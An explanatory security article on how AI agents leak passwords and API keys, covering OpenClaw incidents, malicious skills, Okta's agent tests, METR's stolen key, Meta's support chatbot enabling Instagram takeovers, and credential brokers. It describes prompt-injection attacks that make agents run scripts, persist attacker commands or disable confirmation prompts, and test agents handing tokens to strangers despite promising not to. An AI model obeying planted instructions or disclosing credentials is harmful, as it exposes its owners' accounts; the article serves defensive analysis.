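| Shared database | OAuth access and refresh tokens for connected tools |
| Database of each agent | Logins for model providers, and transcripts of conversations |
| Logs | Summaries of the agent's actions, error messages, web addresses |
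| Sandbox folders | Copies of files that the agent has read or written |
| Memory of the running gateway | The keys in current use |

Transcripts are easy to overlook. If a user pastes a password into the chat, or the agent runs a command that displays one, the password can stay in the transcript long after the user has forgotten it. OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts, but users can add redaction patterns for their own tokens, which suggests that the built-in patterns don't catch everything.

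OpenClaw's developers recommend encrypting the disk and letting only the owner's account read the folder that holds the keys. This protects the keys from a laptop thief and from other people who use the computer, but not from the agent, which normally runs under the owner's account.

Users can also replace a key in the configuration file with a reference to a password manager or another store. The gateway then looks up the key when it starts and keeps it in memory. These references are optional for each credential, and OpenClaw doesn't support them for OAuth refresh tokens. Its developers warn that references don't isolate the agent from the secrets, because the agent can still open any file that contains a plaintext copy, including backups and old configurations.

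### Control pages on the open internet

An OpenClaw user manages the agent through a control interface, a web page that only the user should be able to reach. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of these interfaces on the public internet. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated this case and three others in a report dated 9 February. The researcher could read the configuration file, which contained credentials for various connected applications. He could also use the chat to make the agent run its skills, which gave him full administrator rights inside the container where the agent ran.

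The researcher did not need a planted instruction or a stolen password, and 2FA on the connected accounts would not have stopped him from using the tokens in the file. A login on the control interface would have kept him out. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the installer now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication. Version 2.0 came out in August, seven months after his discovery.

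### The stolen gateway token

An owner could lose control of her gateway even if it accepted connections only from her own computer. The control interface accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, then automatically connected and sent the stored gateway token. Clicking a malicious link or visiting a malicious site could therefore send her token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then get past the local restriction because the owner's own browser, running on her computer, made the connection to the gateway. The maintainers' notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

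With the token, the attacker could change the agent's settings and run commands on the machine. MITRE adds that the attacker could turn off the agent's requests for user confirmation. Approval prompts are a weak safeguard if the token that controls the agent can also disable them.

OpenClaw version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January (The Hacker News, 2026), asks the user to confirm any new gateway address. An owner whose token had already leaked also needed a new one. If an attacker had used the old token, the owner had to treat every key on the machine as copied and look for anything the attacker had left behind.

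An attacker could also gain lasting control without the token. MITRE describes a demonstration in which the security company HiddenLayer used instructions on a web page to get OpenClaw to run a script. The script added instructions to the text the model receives at the start of later sessions. After that, the attacker could send the agent new commands from their own server.

### Malicious skills

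OpenClaw users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the model, often with program code. Users can download skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, or 12 per cent, were malicious. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* puts the malicious share in February at roughly 20 per cent, but Koi's figures give just under 8 per cent.

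Most of these skills deceived the user instead of the model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of the first 341 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Macs. Auth0, an Okta company that sells a way of delegating access to agents, argues that the campaign was mainly after the file where OpenClaw kept its keys in plain text. Every skill could read that file, so it was certainly an attractive target. But a general password stealer also takes much that is unrelated to OpenClaw, so moving the keys elsewhere would have protected only part of what the victims lost.

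A skill can also attack through the model. MITRE describes a demonstration skill with a hidden prompt that led to arbitrary code execution on the user's system. The agent carried out the instructions with its own permissions, so the skill did not need to break in.

### Skills that print their keys

Most skills that leak credentials are the work of careless developers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied SkillsMP, a larger marketplace whose skills work with several agents. They took a random sample of 17,022 from its 170,226 skills and narrowed it down in stages:

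1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the typical first letters of an API key, and checked whether the skill might send, store or print them. This left 3,156 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction. In 1,427 cases they saw something suspicious.
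3. Three of the researchers compared what each of these skills did with what its description promised. They cleared 907, mostly because a skill that connects to a service has to send that service a key.

This left 520 skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The researchers judged 437 of the skills vulnerable through negligence and 83 malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200 affected skills. The true number is probably higher, because the first stage excluded any skill without a recognisable keyword.

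Half a per cent of the skills in the sample were malicious, while Koi found 12 per cent on ClawHub. The teams used different methods, and a concentrated campaign had targeted ClawHub, so neither figure applies to skills in general.

Of the 1,371 issues that came from negligence, 1,007 (73.5 per cent) were cases in which a skill displayed a secret, usually through a print command that the developer had used for debugging. These cases make up 59 per cent of all 1,708 issues. In an ordinary program on a laptop, only the user sees the printed text. An agent, however, adds a skill's printed output to the model's context, because the model needs it to decide what to do next. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token. Anyone who can get the agent to repeat its context can then obtain them, and in OpenClaw's case the output may also end up in a transcript.

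Chen and colleagues' claim that nearly 90 per cent of the affected skills are exploitable in normal use sounds more alarming than their results justify. A key in the model's context has not yet reached an attacker, and 237 of the 520 skills leaked reliably only when the researchers planted an instruction in the content. A leak into the context still makes injection much more damaging, because the attacker can obtain the key itself.

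Another 107 skills had a credential written directly into their published files. Many of their developers removed it after the researchers reported the problem, but the credentials remained in more than 50 copies of the code made by other people. Deleting a key from a file doesn't cancel it, so the developer has to revoke it with the service that issued it, which disables the key in every copy.

Conventional scanners would miss most of these problems. In 76 per cent of the affected skills, the leak could be found only by reading the written instructions and the code together. About 72 per cent of the cases with a built-in credential also showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding tool. The researchers suspect that these tools spread bad habits, but they don't report how common such signs are among skills without a leak, so we can't tell from this figure whether they are right.

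### What Okta's test agents gave away

The safest arrangement of files doesn't help much if the agent hands over a key when someone asks for it. Kirk and Daly tried this with OpenClaw agents and test accounts, and published the results in April 2026:

| Set-up | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website | dolphin-mistral:7b | It entered its passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens in the email field |
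| The owner has permanently allowed access to some items in the Mac's password store | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It sent a Wi-Fi password to the attacker over Telegram |
| The attacker has taken over the owner's Telegram account, and the agent has full access to her computer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The attacker obtained an OAuth token, although the agent had agreed not to show it in the chat |
| Someone asks for the refresh token of a test Gmail account | Not stated | It sent the token, then warned that the user should revoke it |
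| Someone asks for a report on how OpenClaw handles its secrets | Not stated | It gave an accurate report |
| Someone asks for code that would expose credentials in the agent's context | A Claude model | It refused |

No one attacked the agent in the pie shop test, and its only instruction was to complete the form. But the agent used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers removed the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the models most people use.

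The two tests with named Claude models are more instructive because the attacker wrote to the agent in the owner's own chat. In earlier cases, the planted instructions came from web pages and invitations, which developers train models to distrust. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from everything else would still have accepted the attacker's messages as the owner's. The agent's caution about secrets was the only remaining obstacle, and it wasn't reliable.

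Two-factor authentication on the chat account is useful. The account works as a login to the agent and everything it can reach, so a second factor that keeps a stranger out of Telegram also keeps them away from the Gmail token. Many people who carefully protect their bank account would not think to do the same for a chat account.

In another test, the agent needed a login for the social network X and asked the user to type her credentials into Telegram, where chats with a bot are not end-to-end encrypted. Kirk and Daly give single examples without success rates, so their tests show that these disclosures can happen but not how often. Okta also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells access controls for agents.

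### Coding agents without a person watching

Some agents work with no user in the conversation. A software project can have an agent read each new bug report or proposed change, run commands to investigate, and post a reply. On a public project, strangers can submit these, and the agent's environment may contain the project's keys.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for security testing, examined three of these coding agents in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. He recovered secrets from Anthropic's pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026). He also found that Google's tool did not enforce a restriction its operator had configured, a problem that Google's advisory rates at the maximum severity of 10. In OpenAI's tool, one stage of a job could leave behind material that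 the next stage trusted. Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covered his presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August.

Planted text started these attacks, but Meged says the flaws are in the software around the model. Suppose one check approves a command because it only reads a file, and a later step publishes the command's output because it publishes all output. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they can put a secret on a public page. Anthropic fixed each problem he reported and paid him for it, and he then found another route. He recommends checking again when a later step uses the result.

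If the project replaces its keys after such a leak, the new ones can leak by the same route until someone repairs it.

### Three weeks on METR's account

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lost a key to an attacker in a way that resembles OpenClaw's exposed control pages, though METR doesn't name the agent software involved. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. An AI tool had written much of the application, and a flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related names.

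The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. He also added his own login key to the server so he could return. Over three weeks, he used about $600,000 worth of a model developer's services, which the developer had given METR for free. METR found no sign that he had obtained any sensitive information.

METR is used to heavy traffic and strange error messages because its evaluations produce both. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no alarming bill arrived, and this kind of key did not support spending limits at the time.

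Would regular rotation have helped? If METR had replaced the key every 90 days and the theft had come at a random moment in that cycle, the chance of a scheduled change within the three weeks would have been

21/90 ≈ 23 per cent.

Even when a change does fall within that period, it comes on average halfway through. Across all cases, 90-day rotation would have shortened the misuse by

(21/90) × (21/2) ≈ 2.5 days,

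which is worth about $70,000 if the attacker spent at a steady rate. Weekly rotation would have left him 3.5 days on average, or about $100,000 worth of use. That would be a large improvement, but it assumes he had only the key. He also had his own way back into the server, where he could have collected each new key as METR put it there.

METR responded correctly by revoking the researcher's access, shutting down the server and replacing every credential on it. It has since made its credentials expire sooner, which is sensible for keys that leak without the attacker gaining a foothold.

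In May, attackers tried leaked passwords on METR's login services, requested OAuth grants and tried to phish its staff. METR requires strong authentication and found no sign that they had reached non-public data. The key stolen in March could be used without that authentication.

### Why an API key has no second factor

A program may use its API key thousands of times an hour with nobody present to touch a hardware key or read out a code, so the service accepts the API key alone. The developer may need 2FA to log in to the website where she creates and deletes keys, but this does not protect keys already issued.

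Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their Google key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The developers deleted the exposed keys, switched off access to the Gemini models and turned on 2FA across their accounts. The first two measures stopped the misuse. 2FA makes it harder to log in and create another key, but it would not have blocked requests made with the stolen one.

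A service can add other checks, such as the list of permitted network addresses that protected Okta from the Drift intruders. Such a list works better for a company's server than for a personal agent on a laptop, whose network address changes as it moves between home and a café.

### When a new key helps

As with the Drift tokens, a new key helps only if the thief can't reach the place where the user keeps it. What that requires depends on how the old key leaked:

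| How the key leaked | What has to happen before a new key is safe |
|---|---|
| A developer published it in a skill | Keep the new one out of the published files |
| A skill prints it at every run | Repair or remove the skill |
| A password stealer is running on the computer | Remove the stealer, or use another computer |
| An attacker has his own login to the server | Shut down the server or remove his access |
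| Planted instructions remain in the agent's memory | Delete them |
| The agent's chat account belongs to an attacker | Recover the account and end his sessions |

In every case the user also has to revoke the old key at the service that issued it.

A user who finds a suspicious charge would naturally create a new key and paste it over the old one in OpenClaw's configuration file. The agent then works again, but the new key is as exposed as the old one because the file's permissions haven't changed and the agent can still read it. If a malicious skill took the first key from that file, it can take the second within minutes. Replacing the key in the file with a reference to a password manager helps only if no plain copy remains, and OpenClaw's developers offer an audit command to look for leftovers. For credentials that references can't cover, they recommend isolating the agent at the operating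 system level or using an external program that keeps the key away from it.

The same caution applies to companies that store keys for others. On 16 October 2026, attackers stole AI keys from OpenCode Console, a service for programmers, and some users found charges of more than $1,000. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode told users the next day to revoke and replace their keys. This was the right advice for the stolen keys, but OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in, so users couldn't judge whether it was safe to store the new ones with OpenCode.

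### Spending caps and alerts

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Google security researchers' findings on services that buy and resell stolen AI access, one of them for about $60 a month. A supplier to that service used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly a million dollars. If the keys had been rotated every 90 days, the chance of a scheduled change during those eight hours would have been 0.4 per cent.

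A spending cap works at any speed. If the thief spends r dollars an hour, the victim needs t hours to revoke the key, and the provider enforces a cap of C dollars, the loss is

L = min(C, r × t).

The Mexican developers lost about $1,700 an hour. A spending cap of $500, nearly three times their usual monthly bill, would have stopped the thief after about 18 minutes, even if all three had been asleep. An alert without a cap only shortens the time before the victim reacts. At the rate in Google's case, roughly $125,000 an hour, a victim who takes half an hour to react still loses more than $60,000.

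The provider has to enforce the cap, because a limit in the agent's own software does not apply when a thief uses the key elsewhere. Using a separate key for each project also helps, since each key can have a low limit and the owner can revoke one without stopping the others. Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, recommended both after the OpenCode breach.

An attacker who exhausts a cap also stops the owner's legitimate work, and an organisation like METR, whose normal use comes in large bursts, would have to set the cap so high that a thief could still take a great deal. Alerts are also hard to set when legitimate use is irregular. They may miss the first sign of theft too, because one group that Google's researchers observed tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger an alarm. METR has still added spending alerts wherever its keys allow them.

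Without a spending cap, a customer whose key is stolen depends on the provider's willingness to refund the charges. After attackers broke into the hosting company Railway in October 2026, they ran up an estimated $740,000 on its customers' AI keys. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that Amazon and Google began issuing refunds, OpenAI was deciding case by case, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, refused under its terms of service. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers would not refund.

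A cap also limits only what a thief can spend. It would not stop a thief from using the Gmail token that Okta's test agent gave away, because reading someone's mail costs nothing.

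## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant, an AI chatbot, to attach a new email address to each account, and then resetting the password. Unlike the owner of an OpenClaw agent, who chose to trust it with her credentials, these people had not chosen to give the assistant access to their accounts.

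Meta had built the assistant to deal with an existing problem with user support. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to the company about a dramatic rise in account takeovers. According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, users who struggled to get help from Meta had been turning to the attorneys general instead. Two years later, Meta announced AI support for every Facebook and Instagram account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers, notes that the assistant could reset passwords and do other critical account maintenance.

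### From a chat to a new password

The attackers shared their method on Telegram in videos and screenshots. Krebs on Security (2026) and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* describe roughly this sequence:

1. The attacker made his connection appear to come from the area where the account's owner lived.
2. He started a password reset for her account and opened a chat with the assistant.
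3. He asked the assistant to link his own email address to the account.
4. Instagram sent a one-time code to that address, and he gave the code to the assistant.
5. Instagram let him reset the password, and he chose a new one.

The code in step 4 showed only that the person in the chat could read the new mailbox. This check catches a mistyped address, but an attacker who gives his own address will pass it.

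Meta seems to have treated the location as a sign of account ownership. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) points to Meta's December 2025 announcement of the assistant, in which Meta said its systems had become better at recognising a user's familiar locations and usual device. A familiar location can reasonably make a service less suspicious of a login, but it doesn't identify anyone. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* adds that Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie, which attackers faked with AI.

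### The accounts and the official count

The best-known hacked accounts were the Obama White House account (unused since January 2017) and those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the Obama hack but disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Its spokesman, Andy Stone, also called claims about the accounts of world leaders "totally false", MyJoyOnline reported.

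Many of the targeted accounts were valuable for their usernames alone. Collectors pay a lot for very short ones, and the attackers claimed to have taken several with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, though the takeovers probably clustered towards the end, when the instructions were circulating widely. 404 Media reports that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, so the first thefts may have happened before 17 April.

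Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, counts users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no 2FA, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls its figure an upper bound because account owners may have made some of those resets themselves. The first report of the filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, mistakenly wrote "at least 20,225" instead of "at most". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher number, but the count Meta submitted to regulators has a stated method.

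Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at. They could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth and, according to the letter, could also have accessed connected accounts and linked services.

### Why a strong password didn't help

Suppose an owner had used 16 random characters, drawn from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard. That allows

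94^16 ≈ 3.7 × 10^31

passwords, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 1.2 trillion years to go through them all. The attacker didn't try any. He replaced the password, which takes the same few minutes whether the old one was random or the name of a pet. The cost of taking over an account is that of the cheapest way in:

cost of takeover = min(cost of logging in, cost of recovery).

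A better password raises only the first term. Regular rotation doesn't help either, because a reset replaces whatever password is current.

Recovery normally goes through the owner's mailbox, so an attacker needs access to it. On Instagram, he could supply a mailbox of his own.

After a takeover, the owner no longer knows the current password, so she has to go through recovery herself to set a new one. Someone also has to remove the attacker's email address if it is still linked to the account, because he can use it to request another reset. According to news reports, the assistant linked the address to the account. Meta mentions only that the system sent reset links to addresses that didn't belong to the account, so it's unclear whether they stayed attached.

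### An assistant with the company's authority

In the attacks on Comet, the agent had the same access as its user, so an attacker had to reach that user's agent to get into their account. Meta's assistant had the company's own power over accounts and could change the password of any Instagram user, including people who had never chatted with it.

This is a clear example of a confused deputy. The solution in the salary example, where the assistant acts with the requester's own permissions, doesn't work for account recovery because someone who is locked out has no permissions until they prove who they are.

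The attack also needed no planted text. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) calls it prompt injection, but Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified. He seems right, because the attacker lied about whose account it was but asked for the sort of thing the assistant was there to do, rather than trying to divert it from its job. A real owner who had lost access to her old mailbox might have sent the same message.

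### Did the attackers get past 2FA?

Early reports disagreed about whether the hackers had bypassed 2FA. The CyberSec Guru reported in a headline on 1 June that they had, and The Decoder, drawing on that post, wrote in *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* that they had bypassed it entirely. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* (2026) has a similar headline but quotes a researcher who said the opposite. The strongest contrary case, published two days later in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, concerns Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps.

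| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim about 2FA | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | MacRumors | The assistant appears to have bypassed it in some cases | Reports on social media |
| 1 June | IBTimes UK | The exploit worked on accounts without it | A post by the researcher Dark Web Informer |
| 1 June | Krebs on Security | Even a code by SMS would probably have blocked the takeover | The attackers' own statement that they failed against protected accounts |
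| 3 June | Android Authority | Someone hacked an account that had it | Wong's statement about a secondary account |
| 5 June | Meta | The attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned it on | The company's investigation |
| 10 June | Engadget | Attackers reset passwords on protected accounts but did not get in | A correction to its earlier article |

The evidence that 2FA worked is better. People who advertise a break-in method have little reason to understate what it can do, so the attackers' admission carries some weight. Meta had an interest in protecting its reputation, but it made its statement to a state attorney general, and a false one could lead to penalties. Meta's figure of 20,225 includes only accounts without 2FA, so it doesn't show whether any accounts with 2FA were taken over.

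Two misunderstandings probably account for much of the disagreement. One concerns the code that Instagram sent to the attacker's mailbox, which confirmed a new email address. It wasn't the second factor that the owner had set up for logins, although Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication.

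The other is between resetting a password and logging in. On an account with 2FA, the attacker could reset the password but couldn't log in, because Instagram asked for a code he didn't have. The owner would still find that her password no longer worked, and could easily conclude that someone had got past her 2FA. Wong told reporters about a changed password, repeated reset attempts and being logged out of the app several times, which fits a reset without a login. Android Authority reports that someone hacked the secondary account but not whether they logged in, so it remains a possible exception.

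2FA still protected accounts because the assistant's mistake let attackers link their own email addresses but didn't change where login codes were sent. Krebs describes SMS as the weakest second factor that Instagram offers, so the codes went to a phone or an app, not to the email address on the account. If Instagram had emailed the codes, an attacker who had linked his own address would have received them. 2FA would also have failed if the assistant had been able to switch it off for anyone who claimed to have lost their phone, which is a common request to support staff.

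### The missing check

Meta's letter identifies the fault. When someone asked for a reset link, the system should have compared the address they gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if the two didn't match. Because of a bug, it sent the link anyway. If F(x) is the set of addresses on file for account x, the rule for sending a link to address a should have been:

send only if a ∈ F(x).

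The rule works only if an impostor can't change F(x) first. In the sequence shown on Telegram, the attacker linked his address before he reset the password, so a simple comparison at the reset might find a match. Adding an address therefore needs its own verification. The Decoder suggests a confirmation sent to the original address, or a notification on a device the owner has already verified. Either would have stopped an attacker who had only a username and a plausible location.

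The assistant could not have reliably made this check itself. It could have asked more questions, and a more suspicious model would have turned some attackers away, but if an owner and an impostor can send the same message, no model can tell from the message which of them wrote it. The proof has to come from outside the conversation, and the recovery system has to require it regardless of what the assistant requests.

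Meta went further and wrote that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", with the bug in a separate code path. Most of the press coverage instead described attackers tricking a gullible chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. Both accounts can be partly true, but the decisive failure was in the recovery system, if the test is which change would have stopped the attack. If Meta had replaced the chatbot with a plain web form that asked for an email address, the faulty code would still have sent the link to a stranger. With the code repaired, the system would have refused the request even if attackers had persuaded the chatbot to submit it.

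Meta's defence is still narrow. The company chose to connect a chatbot to account recovery, and a tool that can hand over any Instagram account isn't working properly in any sense that matters to users when the check behind it is broken. Willison advised against connecting a support bot to anything that allows a takeover in one step. Criminals have been talking human agents into such changes for years, so The Next Web is too generous when it suggests that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. But staff who handle calls one at a time may notice when hundreds of strangers ask for the same thing.

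### The fix

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, and cancelled every reset link issued through the faulty path. It put the affected accounts behind an authentication checkpoint and told their owners to choose new passwords. The checkpoint matters most for accounts that attackers had already taken over, because cancelling a reset link doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it.

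The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it knew of the problem. On 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had removed only a button and left the system behind it open. Sellers of stolen usernames profit when people believe this. Stone replied that Meta had already secured the affected accounts, and that some people would receive reset notices or security questions. Some of the later reports may therefore have come from users locked out by Meta's own resets, which look much like an attack to the user. It's harder to dismiss all the reports, because a product director at Meta was among those who reported a hacked account.

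Meta plans to fix the check that compares email addresses before it brings the tool back, and it is reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. The fix will block impostors, but it will also block real owners who have lost access to the email account on file, the people who need recovery most. These owners will need another way to prove who they are. Some will need a person to review their case, and several victims told 404 Media that they had found no way to reach one.

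## Keeping passwords and keys out of the model

If a stranger's text can get a model to reveal a password, an obvious precaution is to keep the password away from the model. A credential broker does this with software outside the model that holds secrets and supplies them to a site or service without showing them to the model.

Most agent software doesn't work this way yet. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no standard practice for protecting agents' credentials and notes that many toolkits guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted settings. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 88 per cent need credentials and 53 per cent rely on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5 per cent use OAuth.

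Two recent brokers cover the main cases. 1Password for Claude handles logins to websites, and Corvic's Security Vault handles the keys that programs use.

### A login with 1Password for Claude

1Password launched the product for Mac users on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta. The user first pairs the two companies' desktop apps. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to verify that the app comes from Anthropic, then asks the user to confirm. Each agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys, so a login the user approves for one session isn't available to another.

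Suppose she asks Claude to find last month's electricity bill in her webmail. According to 1Password, the login works like this:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for a matching login. It can add a short reason, which 1Password treats as an unproven claim and displays as plain text.
2. The 1Password desktop app, which is separate from the browser, shows her the login it has found. She can approve it, choose another, add more logins or refuse. She confirms her choice with a fingerprint.
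3. The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, fills in the username, password and one-time code, and submits the form.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields. Only then does Claude start reading the page again.

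The model receives the login's title, the username or email address, the websites saved with it, and a message indicating whether the attempt succeeded. This is about as much as 1Password's ordinary autofill menu displays. The extension discards the login when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

Agentic Mode, a restricted state, removes 1Password's menus and pop-ups from the tab Claude controls, so Claude can't click on them. This should keep Claude out of the rest of the vault, which Comet's agent opened in Zenity Labs' demonstration.

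### What outsiders have tested

1Password and Anthropic claim all of these protections, but nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of the integration. Zenity Labs tested an earlier arrangement, in which an unlocked extension ran in another company's browser.

CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) warned that a malicious page can manipulate the autofill menus that password managers' browser extensions insert into it. 1Password had already said in August 2025 that no comprehensive technical fix exists, but that its extension fills a login only on websites saved with that login. Moving the approval to a desktop app should help, because a web page can't disguise a window outside the browser.

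The fourth step most needs an independent test, because the password is briefly in the page while Claude's extension is running in the same browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents can read masked password fields. 1Password's description suggests that Claude's software does the pausing, so the password's secrecy would depend partly on Anthropic's code. A tester could check whether the password stays secret by recording everything the extension reads during a login.

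1Password lists several risks that it accepts. Malicious software running under the user's account on the Mac can interfere with the protections. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, although the user would still have to approve each one. Once the extension submits the form, the website and any script running on the page have access to the password.

The design is spreading. In October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which is meant to work with Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and other agents. Its partners include Perplexity, which makes Comet.

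### Two factors, one approval

In the webmail example, the service asks for a password and a one-time code. 1Password supplies both from one vault after one fingerprint scan. Cohen and Culea (2026) present this as a convenience in *1Password for Claude*. A business owner can get a revenue summary from the payment service Stripe "without going through MFA" (multi-factor authentication).

1Password's own staff have said for more than a decade that people who store the secret for their 2FA codes next to the password do not have second-factor security. Goldberg (2015) made this point in *TOTP support comes to 1Password*. Barker (2023), in *1Password and 2FA*, called the result two-step verification, because the factors in 2FA must be separate and distinct.

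Both still defend the practice for most users, with good reason. Each code works only once, so a thief who captures a login in transit can't reuse it. A password that leaks from a website is also useless without a current code, and a broker preserves both benefits.

What the user loses is protection against someone who gets into the vault. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of opening it in a given year and, independently, a 1 per cent chance of reaching a separate phone that generates the codes. With everything in the vault, the chance of losing the account this way is 1 in 100. With the codes on the phone it is

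0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because an attacker who is good enough to open the vault may find a way to the phone too.

The mail service would accept the password and code from anyone who had copied the vault's contents. Only 1Password, not the mail service, checks the two things the approval involves, the user's Mac and her fingerprint, which a stranger wouldn't have.

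One approval may also cover several logins. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can work across several sites in a single task without asking the user for credentials at each step. This fits 1Password's description if the user approves several logins in one prompt. For four accounts with 2FA, one fingerprint would then release eight secrets, a password and a 2FA code for each account.

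A user can keep the second factor for her most important accounts on another device and complete that step herself. 1Password recommends a separate authenticator app for the codes that protect the 1Password account itself. Passkeys would be stronger, but 1Password does not yet support them in the Claude integration, so a user who wants Claude to log in has a reason to keep a password on an account that could use only a passkey.

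### Corvic's vault adds the key to each request

A program that calls another service usually attaches a key to each request instead of filling in a login page. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Corvic keeps such keys away from its agents.

An administrator registers a connection, which consists of a service's address, the key, and the part of the request where the key belongs. The agent's code receives only the name of the connection. When that code sends a request to the registered address, trusted software outside the agent's sandbox adds the key on the way out:

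add the key only if address of the request = registered address.

A planted instruction might tell the agent to send its GitHub key to an attacker's server. The agent could still contact the server if the sandbox allowed it, but it would have no key to send, and the trusted software wouldn't add one.

Corvic's vault has to supply the key for every request, whereas 1Password supplies the password only once, and the website's session cookie authenticates the requests after that.

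### Sixteen probes and a connection that failed

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They specified the expected result of every probe in advance.

| Type of probe | Number | Expected security outcome |
|---|---|---|
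| Key tied to the registered address | 5 | 5 |
| Settings of the running program | 2 | 2 |
| Files in the sandbox | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure to unrelated services | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility of the key to the agent's code | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the sandbox's own cloud identity | 2 | 2 |
| An authorized call that should work | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The authorized call went to GitHub, which recognised the account even though the agent's code held no key. The researchers also called echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and found no key in the replies. OpenAI's interface rejected their request because it carried no authentication. Inside the sandbox, they found no secrets in 20 environment variables and none of the 12 common credential files they checked for.

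The FRED connection failed because Corvic's vault had stored the key for use in a header, a field sent alongside the request, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a functional failure in which no secret leaked.

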